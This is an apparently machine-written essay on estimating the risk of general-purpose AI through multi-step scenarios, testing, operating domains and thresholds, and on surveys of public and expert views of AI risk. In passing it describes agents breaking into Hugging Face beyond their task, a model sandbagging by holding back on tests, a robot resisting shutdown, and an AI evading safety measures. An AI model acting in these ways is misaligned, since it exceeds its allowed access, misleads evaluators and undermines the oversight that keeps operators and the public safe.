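The third row affects how an assessor responds to a test result. Suppose the coding assistant breaks into a copy of the office network. An assessor who believes the steps are independent will still put the chance of it completing the other four at 1 in 10,000, while one who suspects that the steps rely on a shared ability will put it at 1 in 16 and examine those steps urgently.

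The last row assumes that the attempts are independent once we know whether the model has the ability, and that nobody reacts to the early ones. In practice people often would react, and this kind of dependence lowers the risk. If the break-in sets off an alarm and administrators disconnect the control computers, success at the second step makes the third less likely. Carlsmith expects something similar on a larger scale, where serious failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. He warns, though, that these responses may come too slowly if AI abilities grow very fast, or may fail to fix the underlying problem.

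When a scenario involves narrow systems, a single factor can also make every step more likely, but that factor usually lies outside the systems. For example, if an attacker uses five specialised programs, one for each step, the attacker's skill makes all five steps more likely. The broad ability then belongs to a person, so an assessor should look at who can obtain the programs and what those people know.

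The opposite error is to find a story more likely because it is detailed. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in a 1982 study of professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though a break following an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the whole story easier to imagine.

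Splitting a scenario into steps exposes this error, because every added detail becomes one more thing that has to happen. If the power cut begins with the assistant finding a password in a file named after the engineer's dog, that detail makes the scenario more vivid but less probable. A low probability for this exact scenario doesn't mean that the risk of a power cut is low, since the assistant could find a password in many other places. The assessor should remove details that aren't necessary for the harm before estimating any probabilities.

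Splitting a scenario into too many steps can make the estimate too low. Someone who gives a step a 50% chance might divide it into three smaller steps and, feeling unsure about each, give each of them 50% too. The step's estimated probability then falls to 12.5%, although nothing about the world has changed. Carlsmith warns about biases in many-step arguments, including the difficulty of fully imagining that the earlier premises have come true. One safeguard is to also estimate the probability of the whole scenario directly, and to investigate if the two estimates are far apart.

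### What a clean test can show

Testing can replace some of these guesses with measurements, more easily for narrow systems than for general ones. Wang and colleagues write that tests of a task-specific system can be targeted, well-scoped and reproducible. Tests of the coding assistant have none of these advantages. Results are hard to reproduce because each vendor adds its own instructions, tools and further training, so two evaluators may be testing different systems.

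For this reason, Wang and colleagues criticise SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it was reasonably capable of causing critical harm. They argue that the harm also depends on the users, the product built around the model and the organisation that installs it, and that testing the model alone leaves these out.

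Splitting the scenario into steps restores some of the clarity that testers lose when a system is general. "Can this assistant, on this laptop, reach a copy of the control network within eight hours?" has a clearer target and a narrower scope than "Is this assistant safe?", and another team with the same setup can repeat the test. The answer covers only one step on one installation, but the scenario requires every step, so it fails there if the assistant cannot complete this one.

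Clean results still leave room for failure. After *n* independent trials without one, we can't confidently rule out a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, a limit known as the rule of three. It comes from the chance that a system with failure rate *p* has a clean record, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1%. A system that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of getting through all 300.

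A 1% limit on the failure rate may be reassuring for a minor fault but almost useless for a catastrophic one. If a company gives its coding assistant 1,000 jobs a day, a 1% rate means ten failures a day.

The rule also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Evaluators of the route planner can draw 300 journeys at random from last year's deliveries, which will resemble next year's unless the roads or the customers change. For the coding assistant, the dangerous jobs may be rare. Suppose that in one job in 10,000, the assistant can't finish the task by permitted means and also has a path to the control network. A random sample of 300 jobs would have about a 3% chance of including at least one such job. Testers therefore have to create these situations deliberately and estimate separately how often they arise in ordinary work.

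Because a broad ability affects many steps, failing at several of them is more informative than it would be for unrelated abilities. In the illustrative case, the chance that the model had the ability began at 20%. If it fails one test at each of the five steps, that chance drops to

(0.2 × 0.5⁵) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.8%

This works only if the model tried. A model that recognised the test and held back, or one that misunderstood the instructions, would produce the same five failures. Testers can reduce the second problem by giving the model good tools, clear instructions and several attempts.

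### Three remedies compared

One remedy is to assess a general system for a narrower use. Engineers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is designed to work properly, such as mapped city streets in daylight without snow. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes the same approach for AI. In a thread about the paper, Khlaaf explains that without defined limits on its operation, a model has too many possible applications and risks to evaluate. Trail of Bits (2023), the security firm that published the paper, similarly argued to the US government that no one can hold an AI system to account without a defined context, and that auditors should test verifiable claims about what the system is supposed to do.

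An operating domain for the coding assistant might cover repairs to billing software, on machines with no route to the control network, with a programmer reviewing every change. Testers could then sample realistic jobs from that domain and apply the rule of three to a defined set of jobs. But describing a domain doesn't keep a system inside it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face discussed their precisely defined task and then went beyond it. The restriction on network access is therefore much more reliable if engineers have removed the route than if a document merely forbids using it.

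Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries use a broader method, probabilistic risk assessment, to trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each. In a nuclear power station, for example, they can combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and generators to estimate the chance of damage to the reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to general-purpose AI systems. The assessor examines a system's abilities, knowledge and means of acting, traces how each could lead to harm in society, and records the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. Because past data are scarce, the assessor estimates probabilities in broad bands, such as powers of ten.

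Wisakanto and colleagues recognise that the comparison with a power station is imperfect. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system, unlike a pump, may also look for a new way round a safety measure and discover a failure that nobody put in the diagram. They liken the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

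Recording assumptions is still valuable, because others can then find the bad ones. Broad bands alone don't protect against the dependence error. The two answers in the five-step example, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 160, are almost three powers of ten apart, even though both calculations use the same probability for each step. Nuclear engineers already have to consider common causes, since one flood can stop two backup generators in the same basement. An assessor of a general-purpose system should treat its broad abilities the same way and record which steps each one affects.

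The third remedy is to test for specific dangerous abilities and decide in advance what to do if a model has them. Chin reports that the safety frameworks of leading AI developers generally include such tests. They mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Developers set a threshold at which a test result triggers the planned response. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can take over a defended company network unaided until the model has stronger safeguards.

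Thresholds suit general systems because they don't require anyone to list every use of a model. They also force people to decide what would change their minds before they know the result or have a product to sell. But a developer that writes its own threshold, runs its own test and profits from the release has reasons to be lenient at each stage. Separate thresholds can also miss the risk from several steps combined. If each threshold is an 80% success rate at one step, a model that succeeds 50% of the time at each of five steps stays below every threshold, yet completes the whole chain about 3% of the time if the attempts are independent.

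The utility would benefit more from using these remedies together. A risk assessment would identify crossing to the control network as the most important step. An operating domain would exclude that network, and engineers would disconnect it. A capability test on a copy would then show how much depends on the disconnection. If the assistant crosses easily whenever a route exists, the utility should treat any new cable between the two networks as a serious safety decision.

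### Whether anyone can test an unscoped system

In a 2024 paper on the ideologies behind the pursuit of AGI, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by ordinary engineering principles, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. An engineer testing a bridge knows what loads it has to carry, but a system meant to do anything has no such specification, so its testing can never be complete. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should instead build systems with a defined scope.

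This is a strong argument against a company that says its general-purpose model is safe without saying for what. Wang and colleagues reach a similar view of model-level tests, and the rule of three supports it, since 300 clean trials establish nothing about kinds of input they did not include. The argument also rightly places the burden of proof on the vendor. Customers shouldn't have to prove that a system is dangerous when the vendor chose to sell it with such a wide scope.

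Testing can't prove that the coding assistant is safe in every use, but it can show that the assistant can do one dangerous thing, even if the system has no defined scope. If the assistant crosses from the office network to the control network once in 20 attempts on a copy of the networks, the utility knows that the step is possible and can act on it. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the assistant might succeed with a different prompt, a new tool or the next version of the model.

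Gebru and Torres could answer that a list of dangerous abilities is never complete, and that passing the tests on it may give people false confidence. That is a real danger, particularly if a company advertises the results as proof of safety. Their recommendation avoids this danger for the route planner, whose scope is small enough to test well, but it is less help to a utility whose programmers already use a general-purpose assistant every day. The utility can stop using the assistant, or restrict what it can access and test the steps that would do the most damage. If it keeps the assistant under those restrictions, its report should list the untested steps alongside those the assistant failed to complete.

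## How a product's scope shapes what people believe about AI risk

Few people with an opinion about AI risk have tested whether a model can attack a utility's network. Most judge AI by the products they use and by how companies and newspapers describe them. Someone who uses a coding assistant all day may hear that AI could black out a country and picture a tool that suggests the next line of code. The claim then sounds as absurd as it would about a route planner, even if the assistant runs on a general model.

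The user may react that way because they treat one product as typical of all AI. They may also judge from one task how the assistant would do on another, so that a silly arithmetic mistake makes it seem incapable of anything dangerous. Or they may react to a label, since "program" and "superintelligence" bring very different machines to mind. A comparison with familiar software, such as Wooldridge's with a spreadsheet, can have a similar effect.

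People differ in what they picture when they think of AI. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, cite research in which a quarter of the British population conflated AI with robots. Someone who pictures AI as a robot may dismiss the midwinter power cut scenario because no such robot exists, even though the scenario doesn't need one.

### Inferring one ability from another

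Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to the next. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers didn't tell participants the name of any model. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and keeping track of players who swap positions in a football match.

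For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, an early language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, so people's inferences follow a pattern. BERT predicted that people revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to an easy question about colour had little effect on expectations about difficult chemistry, but a wrong answer lowered them.

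That is a sensible way to judge a person, because someone who can't do easy problems usually can't do hard ones. It works less well for models, whose abilities are uneven. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, correctly worked out an economic quantity but then got a piece of basic arithmetic wrong. People who had seen the correct economic answer had become more confident that the model would get the arithmetic right.

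A better model can be less reliable in use if people overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. Users who give the first model only arithmetic will get only right answers. But if they conclude that the second can do any mathematics and give it equal amounts of all three kinds, a third of its answers will be wrong.

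To compare real models, the researchers scored how well people's confidence matched each model's answers. If *b* is a person's confidence that the model will be right, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

α is the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one. A person uses the model only when their confidence that it will answer correctly is at least α/(1 + α). When α was 1, a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the highest of the eight scores, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When α was 99, a threshold of 99%, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the highest, 0.392.

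The researchers conclude that larger models can cause false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence that larger models are worse than smaller ones in this respect is thin, because the difference is very small and the researchers used BERT's predictions instead of people's actual beliefs. The models are also old, and users may have since learned where such systems fail.

The study measured whether people expect correct answers, not whether they expect harm. A programmer who thinks the coding assistant would introduce errors into the grid's control software might find a deliberate attack less believable and an accident more believable.

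### What a label changes

In Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, the researchers changed only the name of a system. In their first experiment, 397 people each read one of ten terms and rated whatever it referred to on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for five of the terms:

| Term | Controllable | Human-like | Capable |
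|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 4.22 | 1.65 | 4.23 |
| Computer program | 3.91 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.52 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.43 | 1.93 | 3.44 |
| Decision support system | 3.37 | 2.33 | 3.45 |

Participants thought "artificial intelligence" was harder to control and more human-like than a "computer program", but about equally capable. A story about a system escaping control may therefore sound more believable when the system is called an "AI" rather than a "program".

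A narrow-sounding name doesn't always reassure people. Participants considered a "decision support system" no more controllable than AI and almost as human-like, even though the name suggests that it only advises. This may be because the term was among the least familiar of the ten terms.

The same participants also judged whether the system would do better or worse than a person at 13 tasks, such as forecasting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. The label had no detectable effect on these judgments. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a person may have led participants to think of every system simply as "not a human".

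In their second experiment, 622 participants read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system told him which part of a machine to check. In the other, it evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. When the story called the evaluator "artificial intelligence", participants rated its fairness 3.00 out of 7 on average. They gave a "computer program" hardly more, 3.15, but gave a "sophisticated statistical model" 4.05, which was the largest difference between any two labels in that version. An "artificial intelligence" that only assigned maintenance work got 5.62, so changing the task made about two and a half times as much difference as changing the label.

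The label can still change a study's conclusion. This experiment partly repeated earlier research by Min Kyung Lee, who found no significant difference in trust between a human manager and an "algorithm" that assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but when they called it an "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence", people trusted it significantly less than the manager. People's answers to a poll about "AI" may therefore not reflect what they would think of the same software under another name.

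These experiments predate ChatGPT, and "AI" may now make people think of a chat window. "Superintelligence" probably suggests even less human control, but it was not one of the study's ten terms.

Researchers make such associations too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that human-like conceptions of AI prevail, and that many papers connect loss of control with consciousness or sentience. This language may make a scenario sound more frightening to some readers and sillier to others, but it has little to do with whether the scenario is credible. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, needed no feelings to resist being switched off.

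### What the system does, and where

People also respond to what a system is for. Kieslich and colleagues surveyed 891 people in Germany in 2019, assigning each at random to questions about medical treatment, loans or job recruitment. Participants rated how threatening they would find AI that recognises something, predicts it, recommends an action or decides on one. There were three statements for each function, and averaging them gives these results on a scale from 1 (not threatening) to 5 (very threatening):

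| Function | Medical treatment | Loans | Job recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise | 1.92 | 3.09 | 3.17 |
| Predict | 2.27 | 2.77 | 3.69 |
| Recommend | 2.35 | 3.10 | 3.24 |
| Decide | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.34 |

In all three fields, people found systems that make decisions much more threatening than systems that make recommendations. The difference was largest in medicine, at about 1.5 points. Many people therefore seem to share the intuition behind the argument from function, that a system is safer if a person makes the final choice, though the survey doesn't test whether they are right.

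The field also matters. People worried less about a system that recommends a treatment than about one that recommends whom to hire. Two people could agree about every product in the table and still give opposite answers to "Is AI threatening?" if one was thinking of medicine and the other of hiring.

The participants weren't representative of Germany, since they came from an online panel and 82% had the country's highest school-leaving certificate. The questions were also about everyday threats. People may find recruitment software more threatening than a medical system because they expect to apply for jobs, without thinking that either could kill thousands.

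Opinion polls show a similar gap between views of particular uses and views of AI as a whole. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 US adults. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But 74% thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 66% said the same about developing new medicines. However, 73% wanted AI to have no role in advising people about their faith in God.

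These answers are compatible, because a person can welcome better forecasts and still worry about AI because of job losses, faked videos or systems that don't exist yet. Support for using AI in weather forecasting therefore doesn't show that the public is unworried about AI, nor does general concern show that people object to their route planner.

The Pew survey came a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it can't show how people reacted. To measure that, a pollster would have to repeat the questions about both "AI" and particular products. If concern about "AI" had risen but concern about the coding assistant at work hadn't, people would probably be thinking of the incident as involving a different kind of system, even though the assistant might contain a similar model.

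### Tools and agents in the minds of experts

Knowing more about AI doesn't remove these differences. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work on or study machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to form two groups.

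Field calls one of these viewpoints "AI as a controllable tool". People who held it tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People with the other viewpoint, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The division resembles the dispute over Omohundro's robot, in which one side pictured an ordinary chess program and the other pictured a machine that understood its off switch.

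The two groups aren't opposing camps, however. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

Many respondents didn't know the main ideas of AI safety research. For example, only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is Omohundro's claim that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Respondents familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, were also less likely to agree that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI (15%, compared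 with 41% of the others).

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

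The survey included an experiment that could have separated cause from effect. Field randomly assigned each participant to read one of four short passages: three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed. Reading a short passage teaches less than studying a subject, but this result doesn't support the idea that more information would change experts' minds.

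About 10% of the people Field invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Fewer than a dozen participants were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme where Field did the project. The survey is therefore better evidence of what the two viewpoints are than of how many experts hold each.

### A main worry and a probability

A much larger survey suggests that few AI researchers worry most about extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports on a University College London survey of 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. The team hand-sorted 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into 51 categories, with up to three categories for each answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the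 effect on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk.

Another survey seems to show the opposite. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term future of AI, asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half answered 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

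Both results can be true of the same people. Imagine 100 researchers who each think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction and a 90% chance that it will flood elections with false stories. If they all name the more likely harm as their main worry, nobody names extinction, even though each gives it a probability that most people would find alarming. Similarly, if a power company's staff named pay or staffing as their main worry, we would learn almost nothing about the chance of a long blackout.

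The 3.4% also depends on how the team divided the categories. Three other categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). If no answer fell into more than one of these four categories, together they would make up 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the survey's main coder admits that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" and that sorting the answers required subjective judgement. The malicious use category also doesn't distinguish between harassment and a deliberate pandemic, and Karanam notes that few respondents who worried about misuse described a specific case.

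Researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues had many different worries about AI, and few put extinction first. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, rather than as potential superintelligence, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Respondents' fears were related to how general they expected AI to become. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

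Asking for a probability has its own problems. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them presupposed the existential-risk perspective. For some, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine that can outperform humans at every task. Dietterich thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

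Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will ever build such a machine, and a 10% chance of extinction if someone does. The overall probability of extinction from it is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. A headline that gives the 10% figure without mentioning that it assumes the machine is built doubles the researcher's estimate.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Respondents had to invent a scenario or answer from a general impression. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

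Grace is right that the question is worth asking, since an open question about one main worry can't reveal a small but serious probability. But the percentages would be more useful if respondents also had to describe the system they had in mind and how it would cause the harm. Dietterich doubts that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. If he is right, their answers show what researchers believe but are only weak evidence of how large the risk is. Both surveys also predate the July 2026 incidents, and neither asked about a particular product.

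O'Donovan and colleagues report that 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of UK adults in a 2023 government survey. Yet both groups most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Both may be choosing the harms they have already seen, so their agreement doesn't prove that these are the greatest dangers.

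### An experiment on product scope alone

None of these studies varied a product's scope alone. Langer and colleagues changed the system's name, and Kieslich and colleagues changed its function and field, which also changes what people have to lose. We therefore don't know how much less credible a catastrophe sounds when a general-purpose model is sold as a coding assistant.

A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers would write two true descriptions of one model. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would read that it is a coding assistant that helps programmers write and repair software. The others would read that it is a general-purpose AI system that can plan, answer questions in many fields and write software. Everyone would then read the same list of permissions and the same step-by-step account of the midwinter power cut, and answer the question: "Could this system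 carry out the steps described?"

Without the list of permissions, people might reasonably guess that a coding assistant has access to less, and a difference between the groups could then reflect that guess rather than the product's scope.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect that the researchers want to detect. Suppose 50% of people would answer yes about the general system and 40% about the coding assistant. With the usual 5% limit on false positives and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs roughly

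(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

people. The 1.96 comes from the limit on false positives and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 per group would be enough. If the true difference were only five percentage points, from 50% to 45%, each group would need about 1,560.

The researchers should also recruit more people than they need. Langer and colleagues excluded 100 of the 722 participants in their second experiment, mostly for failing an attention check. At that rate, the researchers would need to recruit about 450 people per group to keep 390.

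A third group could help explain any difference. These participants would read the coding-assistant description plus a sentence saying that the underlying model is general-purpose and can do many other kinds of work. If they answered like the people who read about a general system, the original gap would be due to missing information, which vendors could supply. If they answered like the people who read only about a coding assistant, the product's advertised purpose would be influencing them even when they knew the model was general-purpose. Comparing all three groups with one another would take a little over 500 people in each, because more comparisons mean more chances of a false positive.

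It would also help to ask all participants about a harm within the advertised scope, such as deleting a company's software by mistake. If the coding-assistant group found this harm less believable too, the description would be making the system seem less dangerous in general, rather than making people think it couldn't act outside programming.

Even if the result were clear, someone would have to test the system to find out which group had judged it correctly. Suppose 50% of the people who read about a general system said it could carry out the steps, and 40% of those who read about a coding assistant said the same. If the system could carry them out, 50% of the first group and 60% of the second would be wrong. If it couldn't, 50% and 40% would be wrong. Both groups judged the same model with the same permissions, so the ten-point gap can come only from the description or from chance.
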